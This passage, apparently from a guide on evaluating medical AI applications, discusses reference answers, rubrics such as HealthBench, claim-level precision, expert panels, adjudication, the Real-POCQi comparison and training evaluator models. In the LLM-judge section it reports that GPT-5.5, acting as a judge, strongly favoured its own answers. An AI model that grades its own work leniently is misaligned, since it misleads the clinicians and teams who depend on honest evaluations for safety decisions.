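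Reference answers can also be too short. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, four to six experts independently answered each question. Their answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. Much of a model's answer will therefore have no counterpart in the reference, so an evaluator has to decide whether the extra material is useful, harmless or wrong.

An evaluator doesn't need a reference answer to check grounding, meaning that a source such as the patient's record supports every claim. Grounding checks are good at catching invented statements in a summary, but they can't show whether the source is current or whether the summary leaves out something important, such as a drug allergy.

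A rubric suits questions with many acceptable answers. Experts list what a good answer should contain and what it must avoid, usually with points for each item. *WHBench* applies the same 23 criteria to every question and takes off extra points for safety failures. Other benchmarks use a separate list for each conversation, which takes far more expert time but lets experts include the exact drug or symptom that matters.

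In a head-to-head comparison, the evaluator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This is often easier than giving a score, and it lets an expert respond to qualities that nobody thought to write down. It is a good way to choose between two versions of an application, but it can't establish that either is safe. Version B might win 70 of 100 comparisons while both versions miss the same emergencies. Comparisons also don't show whether an application's failure rate is within a set maximum, which most of the pass marks in a medical test depend on.

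*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that an LLM judge's choice of the best response can depend on the order in which it sees them. A team can show the judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. A rubric or a reference is still a better basis for a high-stakes release decision, and head-to-head comparison is most useful for choosing among versions that have already passed.

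### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer can be mostly accurate but contain a dangerous error. IMDA therefore recommends splitting the answer into short claims, by hand or with an LLM, and checking each one. Precision is the share of these claims that are accurate. Completeness, also called recall, is the share of the necessary information that the answer provides.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. An expert's reference answer makes five claims: ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding; avoid it; paracetamol is a safer choice; take no more than 4 g of paracetamol a day; and get urgent help for black stools or vomiting blood. The application's answer also makes five:

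| Claim in the application's answer | Accurate? | Matches a claim in the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid ibuprofen | Yes | Yes |
| Paracetamol is a safer choice | Yes | Yes |
| You can take up to 6 g of paracetamol a day | No | No |
| A warm compress may ease the pain | Yes | No |

Four of the five claims are accurate, so precision is 80%. The answer covers three of the expert's five claims, so completeness is 60%. (IMDA's formula for completeness divides all accurate claims in the output by the number of claims in the expected answer. That would give 80% here, because it counts the warm compress. With enough true but irrelevant remarks, the result could exceed 100%. It is safer to count only the expected claims that the answer covers.)

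Neither percentage shows how bad this answer is. It recommends an overdose that could damage the patient's liver, and it omits the warning signs of internal bleeding. An answer that got the dose right but the compress wrong would have the same precision. Experts therefore need to mark the critical claims in advance, and an error in any of them should trigger a hard gate regardless of the percentages.

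Splitting an answer into separate claims can introduce errors. "Take ibuprofen only if your kidneys are healthy" must remain one claim, because dropping the condition changes the advice. Before relying on an LLM to split answers, a team should have an expert check a sample of the LLM's claims against the original answers.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has the best-known medical rubrics. It contains 5,000 conversations between an AI model and a patient or clinician. Some conversations were synthetic, and others came from people trying to make models fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

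Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A model grader, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the response and decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all positive points in the rubric. For example, a hypothetical rubric for a question about chest pain might give 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms, 5 for plain language and −8 for suggesting that the user drive to hospital. A plainly worded response that recommends an ambulance "or driving, if that's quicker" would score (9 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 0.30. A model's overall score is the average across conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

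To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether responses met certain criteria. The set has 29,511 judgements on 3,671 conversations, each labelled by two to five physicians. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these judgements, close to the physicians' agreement with each other. (Macro-F1 averages how well a grader identifies met and unmet criteria, so a grader can't score high by always giving the more common verdict.) In *MeditronFO* (2026), a smaller open model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 on the same set, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

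This is decent evidence that a model can apply such criteria about as consistently as a physician, but physicians don't agree with one another very closely on them. The check also covered only the "consensus" criteria, of which *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) counts 34, and not the thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

The choice of grader also affects the score. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade one of OpenAI's open models, the model scored 6.9 percentage points higher than OpenAI had reported on the full HealthBench benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the hard subset, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus subset. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the grader is named, and a team that changes graders between versions may mistake the resulting difference in scores for progress.

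### The successors of 2026

OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, *HealthBench Professional*, appeared in April 2026 and covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: consulting on a patient's care, writing documents, and doing medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the scoring criteria for each example over three rounds. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on it, even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

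Others have changed how the criteria are written or applied. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and pairs a GPT-5.1 grader with a small judge model that physicians supervised. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) derives its criteria from reference answers that clinicians write and other clinicians review. It is only a pilot, with five tasks and 184 criteria, but models most often failed the criteria with the highest weights. If this holds more widely, a good average score may hide failures on the points that experts consider most important.

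*JHealthBench-L* is the most useful of these for a hospital that wants to borrow someone else's rubric. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan and compared the result with a plain machine translation. In one conversation about chest pain, the translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 responses met that criterion, but 48 met the adapted version, which required Japan's 119. Across all conversations whose text had not changed, grading the same responses with the adapted rubrics reversed 17.7% of verdicts on reworded criteria. It also reversed 7.3% of verdicts on criteria with identical wording, because the grader varied between runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a stable ranking does not show that the individual criteria are right.

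They also found clear mistakes in the original HealthBench. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first aid, and another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medicine. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from HealthBench rather than the translation.

The Japanese team had an LLM draft the adapted criteria, which specialists then accepted, rewrote or deleted. The specialists adopted 80.7% of the drafts and rewrote 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The LLM mostly added detail, while physicians did most of the cutting, splitting and reweighting. The team planned for about an hour of physicians' time per case, half for the specialist and half for two independent reviewers. At that rate, 300 emergency cases would take about 300 hours, and probably longer without an existing rubric to adapt.

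### The case against fixed rubrics

A rubric sets the criteria for a good answer in advance, so an error that its writers didn't foresee may not lower the score. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to benchmark questions. They had another model insert a single error into each answer, from a list of 13 types such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. A grader then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric.

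The most common result was a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the original won about 60% of the pairs on HealthBench, compared with 50% by chance. The result on *HealthBench Professional*, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, was close to chance. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although clinicians agreed strongly that such errors could change a patient's care.

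The errors were artificial, and not all were serious. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined a sample of 117 pairs. In about 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The original answers may also have contained errors. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss because the same pattern appeared on three benchmarks and with three graders.

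*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because people write and weight its criteria without stating the medical evidence for them. It proposes generating criteria from guidelines instead. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes, later compared the 1,135 criteria in *HealthBench Professional* with authoritative guidelines, using an LLM and some manual checks. It found supporting passages for 881, about 89% of those that concerned clinical matters, and contradictions for 28. Most of the physicians' criteria therefore have a sound basis, which answers *GAPS*, but grading against them still misses errors that no criterion mentions.

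The best reply to Farrow and colleagues comes from their own experiments, which suggest that vague criteria cause much of the trouble. In a separate test on known hallucinations, criteria that checked a specific medical fact were twice as likely as others to separate the correct answer from the false one. When the researchers removed those criteria, ties on the hardest cases rose from 3.6% to 39%. To apply "gives accurate dosing advice", the grader must rely on its own knowledge, whereas "states a maximum of 4 g of paracetamol a day" gives it a specific fact to check. An evaluator with no rubric would have to rely on its own knowledge for everything.

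Specific criteria can't anticipate every error, so the researchers also tried checking claims against evidence from a web search. They used 380 pairs that had tied under the rubric. The search-based evaluator listed the planted error among the claims to check in 88.7% of the pairs and found no support for it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody verified how many of those flags were correct. The method is promising for choosing answers for an expert to read, but it is much too noisy to fail an application automatically.

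### Pilot the rubric, then freeze it

Experts also change their minds about what a good answer is once they start grading. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" after watching nine people who build LLM products grade outputs from a task that extracted names from tweets. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how common this was, they decided to accept outputs that were mostly proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, or wanted to change earlier grades. The researchers concluded that nobody can fully determine the criteria before looking at outputs.

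Trained professionals can also change their criteria after seeing responses, as the software practitioners did with their unfamiliar task. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, along with lay users and LLMs. Each wrote criteria after reading a prompt and again after seeing three responses to it. The dietitians started with precise professional standards, such as requiring a cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. They still made changes, and one added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after a response recommended them.

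Some of that drift happens because experts learn from the output, and some because the output lowers or redirects their standards. Before seeing any responses, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that called for follow-up questions to the user, and none about whether the response was understandable. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 0.6 criteria about follow-up questions and 4.2 about understandability. Readability matters, but a dietitian who had seen only fluent responses that asked nothing might never have thought to require follow-up questions. The responses influenced LLMs even more, and the LLMs tended to turn whatever a response contained into a criterion.

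Experts should therefore write their first criteria before they see any output, and then try them on a pilot set. One of Shankar's participants wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 outputs first, which is a reasonable minimum. The outputs should come from several models or versions so that the rubric isn't tailored to one system. Planting a few errors, as Farrow and colleagues did, also helps. If the score doesn't change when an output contains a tenfold overdose, the rubric needs another criterion.

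At least two experts should score the pilot outputs separately, because a criterion they read differently probably needs clearer wording. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The team then freezes the rubric and gives it a version number. The real test uses new cases, and the experts score every output with that version. Otherwise they might judge later outputs by a different standard from earlier ones, and gradually loosening the criteria would have the same effect as lowering the pass mark after seeing the results.

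Experts should still be able to report a danger that the frozen rubric doesn't cover. The scoring form can include a question such as "Is there any other error that could harm the patient?", with space for an explanation. If an expert answers "yes", the team can delay the release without changing any scores. If the team decides that the new problem needs its own criterion, it should issue a new version of the rubric and rescore all the outputs, including those that already passed.

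## Choosing the experts and handling their disagreements

Once the rubric is frozen, experts can score the outputs. Developers will later use these scores to train or check an LLM judge, so if all the experts overlook an error, a judge that also overlooks it will appear to be right.

Studies often rely on very few experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar et al., 2026) examined 49 studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar et al., 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people scored the outputs. Those on clinical decision support had a median of two evaluators, the lowest for any type of application, probably because suitable experts are expensive and hard to recruit.

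Tam and colleagues turned their review into a framework called QUEST, named after the five groups of qualities that evaluators score: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety and harm, and trust. For clinical applications, they recommend six evaluators and at least 130 outputs. They took these numbers from the upper range of earlier studies rather than calculating what a test needs. By the rule of three, 130 outputs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 2.3%, which is too high for most hard gates. QUEST is more useful for its advice on recruiting and training evaluators.

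### Who should score

The best expert is someone who regularly does the task that the application supports, using the same guideline, so "physician" is too broad a qualification for most tests. At Changi, a gastroenterologist could check the follow-up interval, but a pathologist would be a better judge of whether the summary describes the tissue correctly. For the triage chatbot, an experienced triage nurse is probably a better choice than a professor of cardiology.

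There is less evidence than one might expect for matching experts to cases in their own specialty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analysed 60,896 physician judgements and found no sign that physicians disagreed less when they graded within their own specialty. But the analysis had to infer each physician's specialty from the conversations they had graded, so it could easily have missed an effect.

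Some cases need expertise from several specialties, since a drug that protects the heart may harm the kidneys. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had six physicians score AI-written second opinions on 110 difficult published cases. Each case was judged from the standpoint of three specialties. For some criteria, the physicians could also answer "non-evaluable", which is better than making them guess.

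The panel should include people other than doctors. In one of QUEST's worked examples, a hospital testing an application that summarises emergency department notes recruits four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist so that the panel reflects the people who will use the summaries. The pharmacist may notice a dangerous combination of drugs that the others miss.

If patients use the application, they should help evaluate it too, but they need different questions from the doctors. Patients can say whether they understood the advice and what they would do next, which a doctor can only guess, but they usually can't judge whether the dose is right. A team should report the patients' and doctors' scores separately, because an average could hide an answer that is very clear but wrong.

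Local practitioners matter for a similar reason. They know which drugs the clinic stocks and how far away the nearest hospital is. In the Rwandan study, only the clinicians noticed demographic bias.

### Scoring independently and blind

Training can be fairly short. In QUEST's example, evaluators get two hours of instruction and then score ten outputs, with the original records for reference. They discuss where their scores differed before the real scoring starts.

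Evaluators also shouldn't know which model, version or person wrote an output. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, only 41 reported blinding their evaluators, 20 had not blinded them, and 80 gave no information. Removing the model's name is often not enough, because models have recognisable styles. For *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of advice on bone stress injuries, researchers put all the answers into one format and cut each model's typical opening and closing phrases. They also removed the reference lists, so their panel of surgeons, sports physicians, physiotherapists and radiologists could not assess the references.

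Each expert should see the outputs in a different random order. People get tired, and they often become stricter or more lenient as they go along. If version B always comes last, it may look worse than version A for that reason alone.

Experts should finish scoring before they see or discuss anyone else's scores. Otherwise a junior doctor may defer to a senior one, and their scores will agree even when their judgments differ.

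At least two experts should score each high-risk output, because a single reader misses many errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) asked medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers to look for factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Adjudicators, some of them medical experts, then reviewed 834 doubtful passages. An individual first reader had found only 21% of what the medical experts judged to be errors, and all three groups did poorly. These results probably understate the readers' skill, because the adjudicators also counted faults, such as wrong citations, that the first readers were not told to check.

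Two readers who each independently catch 21% of errors would together catch 38%, so a second reader helps, but the pair would still miss most errors. Readers seem to catch more errors when they judge each section than when they give an overall verdict. Most of the longer answers that the first readers unanimously rated fully accurate contained an error in at least one section.

At ten minutes per output, two experts who each score 300 emergency cases would need 100 hours in total. A team that can't double-score everything could do so for the outputs that affect hard gates and a random sample of the rest.

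### Adjudication

When two experts disagree, a third, usually more senior, can decide. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in unusual detail. The researchers wanted reference answers to 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two of four trained oncologists answered each question from the patient's records, without seeing each other's answers or any AI output. They agreed on 326 questions. For the other 174, a senior haematologist compared the two answers, consulted the record again and settled 143. The researchers dropped the remaining 31, nearly all because both oncologists had declined to answer.

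Most of the 143 disagreements were harmless. In 39% the two answers meant the same thing, and in 36% one oncologist had made a slip that would not change the patient's care. Only 12 cases, or 8%, involved different clinical conclusions that would lead to different treatment. The rest came from ambiguous questions or records, different levels of detail, and cases that only one oncologist had answered. A bare agreement rate of 65% would have made the oncologists look much less reliable than they were. (Dropping the 31 questions made sense for that study, but a team testing an application should keep such cases, because the right response to a record without the answer is to say so.)

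The adjudicated answers still contained mistakes. The haematologist reviewed the 115 questions on which an AI system's answers differed from them, and concluded that the system was right on 11. Correcting such labels is sensible, but correcting only those that differ from an application's answers will raise its score unfairly, because nobody looks for mistakes that the application and the reference share.

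If the adjudicator sees only disagreements, errors that both readers missed go unreviewed. Cecil and Freedman therefore also sent their adjudicators passages that an LLM judge, GPT-5, had flagged. Only 2% of the judge's flags looked correct when compared with the passages on which all first readers agreed, but 90% did after medical experts adjudicated the doubtful passages. The 90% figure is probably too high, since the experts read the judge's comments before giving their final verdicts. To limit this influence, adjudicators can record a verdict before reading the comments and then record any change, as Cecil and Freedman's experts did. The adjudicator should also review a random sample of outputs that both readers passed.

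QUEST recommends repeating the cycle of scoring, discussion and retraining until the evaluators reach a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. This target is reasonable for a pilot, but it shouldn't be a condition for accepting the final scores. The myeloma oncologists would have missed it at every level of difficulty, with kappas of 0.69, 0.60 and 0.57, even though they rarely differed on anything that mattered to the patient. Experts can also reach 0.7 by learning to give in to one another.

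### Real-POCQi

The largest public test of this kind on real questions is Real-POCQi (Real-world Point-Of-Care Queries). In this test, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a specialised AI tool for clinicians, with the general-purpose models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions came from physicians who had used OpenEvidence during one week of June 2026. An LLM reworded them slightly to protect privacy.

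149 practising US physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions in 30 specialties. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, with answers from two randomly chosen systems. The answers appeared side by side in random positions, with identical formatting. Physicians rated which answer was better on five dimensions, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Two-thirds of the physicians were assigned to see only the text, and the main analysis used their ratings. The others also saw citations, which make the answers more realistic but can reveal which system wrote them.

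The table shows each system's win difference in the main analysis, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over its three opponents.

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
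| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence came first on all five dimensions. The physicians tended to prefer longer answers, which put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage because its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, however, because it still had a positive win difference on every dimension when its answer was shorter. When only "much better" counted as a win, its lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points, so many of the preferences were mild.

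The physicians agreed only modestly with one another. Two physicians rating the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the dimension, but Feng and colleagues counted ratings within one point of each other as agreement. Two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would agree by that standard 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible combinations). Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 9% on verifiability and 23% to 38% on the other dimensions. Feng and colleagues call the latter range "moderate to high". That is generous, since 21% to 40% is only "fair" on a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch.

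This makes the individual ratings unreliable, but it doesn't undermine the overall ranking, because random differences between physicians largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. Each question received fewer than two ratings on average, often for different pairs of systems, so a team training an LLM judge on these data would have a noisy label for each pair.

### How the LLM judges compared

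Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on how the others ranked. They were also overconfident, producing more extreme win differences than the physicians did. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility.

The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over the dimensions, the correlation with the physicians' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three models into a jury didn't help, as the jury's average correlation was −0.067.

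Tau is a very coarse measure here, so the jury's −0.067 is only weak evidence that it ranked the systems at random. Tau is calculated by subtracting the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then dividing by the total number of pairs. Four systems make only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes tau by 0.33. The five dimensions together have 30 pairs, and if there were no ties, −0.067 means that the jury ordered 14 of them as the physicians did and 16 the other way.

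A judge that picks the right winner and exactly reverses the other three systems has a tau of 0, so a judge with a tau near zero may still usually find the best system. Tau also gives every pair of systems the same weight. The physicians' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini were only 0.6 points apart, well within the margin of error, yet reversing that pair lowers tau as much as ranking GPT-5.5 above OpenEvidence.

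The result is good evidence against relying on an untuned judge for a full ranking, but it doesn't measure precisely how bad these judges were. They were given a simple prompt and used minimal reasoning, so calibration might improve them. A correlation between rankings also can't show whether a judge would catch a dangerous answer.

### Independence

OpenEvidence had a large stake in the outcome. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues say that none of them is affiliated with the company.

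Several features of the design limit the bias. The physicians didn't know which systems they were comparing, and the researchers randomized the pairs and positions. The researchers also fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and the statistician ran it without knowing which system was which. The researchers published the questions, answers and ratings so others can check them. About half of the physicians had no OpenEvidence account. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win difference was 33.8 points among its users and 22.6 among the others, which suggests that familiarity explains some of its lead but not most.

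None of this corrects for who answered the survey. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. People who respond to a company's invitation may think better of its style of answer than those who ignore it, even if they have never used the product. Physicians may also send OpenEvidence the kinds of question it handles well, which would tilt the comparison in its favor. Feng and colleagues partly addressed this by adding 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence still led, but its win difference on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 14.1. The physicians who rated those questions came from the same survey, so this check doesn't test whether recruitment biased the results.

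A rival study reached the opposite conclusion, that general models did better than clinical tools. According to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, Eric Oermann and colleagues compared OpenEvidence and another clinical tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT and Claude, though their GPT and Claude versions were older than those in Real-POCQi. The tests included 100 real clinical questions, and three physicians from a blinded panel of 12 rated each response. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* reported that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and "irredeemable" flaws.

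Feng and colleagues point out that the rival study's physicians came from one institution, scored each answer separately, and were not known to be matched by specialty. They add that its questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT system. In each study, then, real questions favoured the type of product whose users had supplied them. The source of the questions can't fully explain the results, given OpenEvidence's lead on the HealthBench questions, but it gives a hospital good reason to test with questions from its own staff and patients.

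Experts may also lack independence when no vendor is involved. In the myeloma study, the same senior haematologist developed the questions, trained the oncologists, settled their disagreements and classified the AI system's errors. A second oncologist reclassified 46 of the 115 disputed answers without seeing the haematologist's classifications, and the two agreed fairly well (kappa 0.67), but the second reviewer was one of the four who had written the original answers. A small hospital may have to give one person several roles, but it can at least keep the people who built the application, or who want an early release, from choosing the experts.

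### What a disagreement can mean

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. The table lists four common ones.

| Cause | Typical signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or an oversight | The expert changes the score on a second look, or scored very quickly | Correct the score; retrain the expert if it keeps happening |
| An unclear rubric | Many experts split on the same criterion, whatever the output | Reword the criterion and rescore |
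| Missing information | Experts assume different things about the patient | Add the facts, or make asking for them the correct response |
| Real professional uncertainty | Experts see the same evidence and stand by their scores | Keep the spread of opinion |

The most direct test for carelessness is to give experts a few outputs twice, some weeks apart, without telling them. Even careful experts can be inconsistent, however. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had previously diagnosed as atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells) and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from this kind of inconsistency. Very short scoring times are another sign of carelessness. Feng and colleagues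 excluded 18 ratings that took less than ten seconds.

Unusually strict or lenient experts accounted for little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians hardly changed the rate of disagreement.

The verifiability criterion in Real-POCQi seems to have been unclear. The question was "Which answer is easier to verify?", and most of the physicians answered it without seeing citations. Some may have looked for guidelines named in the text, while others may have considered how easily they could look up the claims. Among the physicians who saw citations, OpenEvidence's win difference on verifiability was 59.7 points instead of 26.2, so the display affected how they read the question.

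Missing information is the best-supported cause of expert disagreement. In a subset of HealthBench, physicians labelled each conversation by the kind of uncertainty it involved. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases that lacked context or were ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference, at 13.4%, perhaps because physicians easily agree that an answer should admit uncertainty when the science is unsettled. Teams can therefore prevent some disagreements by writing more complete test cases, but these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

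Asking experts to explain their scores helps to separate oversights from considered opinions, but imperfectly, because people tend to defend their judgements in ambiguous cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, reports that labels for ambiguous items were about nine times as likely to differ from the consensus, yet the people who gave them were less likely than usual to regard their own labels as mistakes. An expert who stands by a score may still be wrong, so the adjudicator should ask for evidence, such as a passage in the guideline.

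### When to keep the spread of opinion

Sometimes a single label is the right choice even when experts disagree. An expert may have good reasons to prefer the European polyp guidelines, but the application should still follow the US guideline because that is the hospital's policy.

In other cases, several answers are acceptable. Suppose the triage chatbot advises that a patient with a swollen leg can wait until tomorrow. Of five physicians who read the advice, three accept it and two want the patient seen today. A majority vote would record the advice as safe, just as if all five had accepted it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises researchers' arguments against this practice. In one study it describes, disagreements about the meaning of sentences persisted as researchers collected more ratings, so the disagreements could not all be noise.

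A team can keep the individual scores at almost no cost and report results separately for the cases on which experts agreed and those on which they didn't. The team can then also distinguish an LLM judge's clear mistake from a score that matches those of two of the five physicians. Two scores per output are too few for this. In HealthBench, 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement was a tie, which is hard to interpret. Starting with two experts and adding three more only where the first two disagree is usually cheaper than having five experts score every output.

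The team must decide whether the application passes each hard gate even if the experts still disagree, because that decision determines whether it ships. A majority vote is a poor way to decide, since the minority may include the only pharmacist or the only specialist in the disease. If any expert reports a possible fatal error, the team should investigate it and treat it as a failure until someone shows from the record or the guideline that it isn't one. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the clinician with final say on hard gates should decide and write down the reasons, along with the dissenting opinions.

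## Training an evaluator model for the field

Once experts have scored a few hundred outputs, a team can use their scores to build an automated evaluator in two ways. It can leave a general-purpose model as it is and improve the prompt, for instance by adding a few scored examples. Or it can fine-tune a model on the scores, which changes the model's internal weights. (Some authors use the word more loosely. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, mean adjusting the judge's prompt and rating scale.)

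Prompting an evaluator model is far more common than training one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that 132 used prompt engineering, 10 used fine-tuning, and 5 used distillation, in which a stronger model supplies the training labels.

### When fine-tuning is worth its cost

The baseline for a fine-tuned evaluator is a frontier model, one of the strongest available, with a carefully written prompt. On narrow judgements, such a model may leave little to improve. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 with a separate prompt for each of several small tasks, such as finding where a diagnosis stood in a list. When an experienced clinician checked the results, each judge had an F1 of at least 0.97. (F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. For a safety judge, precision is the share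 of flagged outputs that are unsafe.) In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 3,685 of 3,864 rubric items, or 95%, although raw agreement can hide missed errors.

Broader judgements leave more room for improvement. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), HealthBench's prompted grader matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement on five of seven themes and fell short on the other two.

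Privacy is the most common reason to look beyond a frontier model. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) used emergency department cases whose text could not be sent to outside services. Privacy is a reason to run the judge somewhere secure, but that doesn't require fine-tuning. Croxford and colleagues ran GPT-4o and o3-mini inside their health system's protected cloud. A hospital without such an arrangement can download an open model and use it without fine-tuning.

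Untuned open models are often poor judges. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested six of them on German clinical documents. Replacing the expert panel with a judge changed 57.2% of the score categories and 41.7% of the winners in head-to-head comparisons, and the judges missed 10.2% of clinical errors. The case for fine-tuning is strongest for a hospital that would otherwise have to rely on such models.

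Price is a weaker reason to train an evaluator than it seems. Croxford and colleagues put the cost of a physician's evaluation of one summary at $50, so scoring each of their 160 training summaries once would cost $8,000. The same money would buy 160,000 judgements from o3-mini at 5 cents each, which would last 13 years at a hospital that checks 1,000 summaries a month. Price is a stronger reason for a service that scores a million outputs a month, which would pay $50,000 a month for o3-mini, or for a hospital that already has the expert scores.

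*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) notes that proprietary models can change version without notice, and a new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. *MedPsy* (2026) scored the same medical models on HealthBench with three graders. CompassJudger-2, a model trained for judging, always gave the highest scores and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest, but the medical models ranked in the same order under all three. An unchanged application could therefore fall below a fixed pass mark because the judge changed.

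A downloaded model, fine-tuned or not, keeps the same weights until someone replaces them. That rules out silent updates, but nobody seems to have tested whether medical judges stay reliable over time. Li and colleagues found no such tests in their review of 49 studies. Fixed weights can also be a problem when a guideline changes. A team can paste the new text into a prompt, but a fine-tuned evaluator may need new expert scores before it stops applying the old rule.

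Before training anything, it is sensible to test a prompted frontier model and an untuned local model on the same expert-scored outputs. Fine-tuning is worth trying if the frontier model is unavailable or too expensive, the local model isn't good enough, and the team will need the same judgement thousands of times, for example to score every polyp summary for unsupported claims. A one-off comparison of two chatbots would not involve enough repeated judgements to justify it.

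### Expert scores, preference pairs and distillation

The most direct way to train an evaluator is on the experts' own scores. Croxford and colleagues gave the model the same material as the physicians (the patient's notes, the summary and the nine-part rubric), followed by one physician's scores. Training raises the probability that the model will produce those scores given that input. Since some physicians had rated more summaries than others, the researchers repeated examples until all seven physicians had equal weight.

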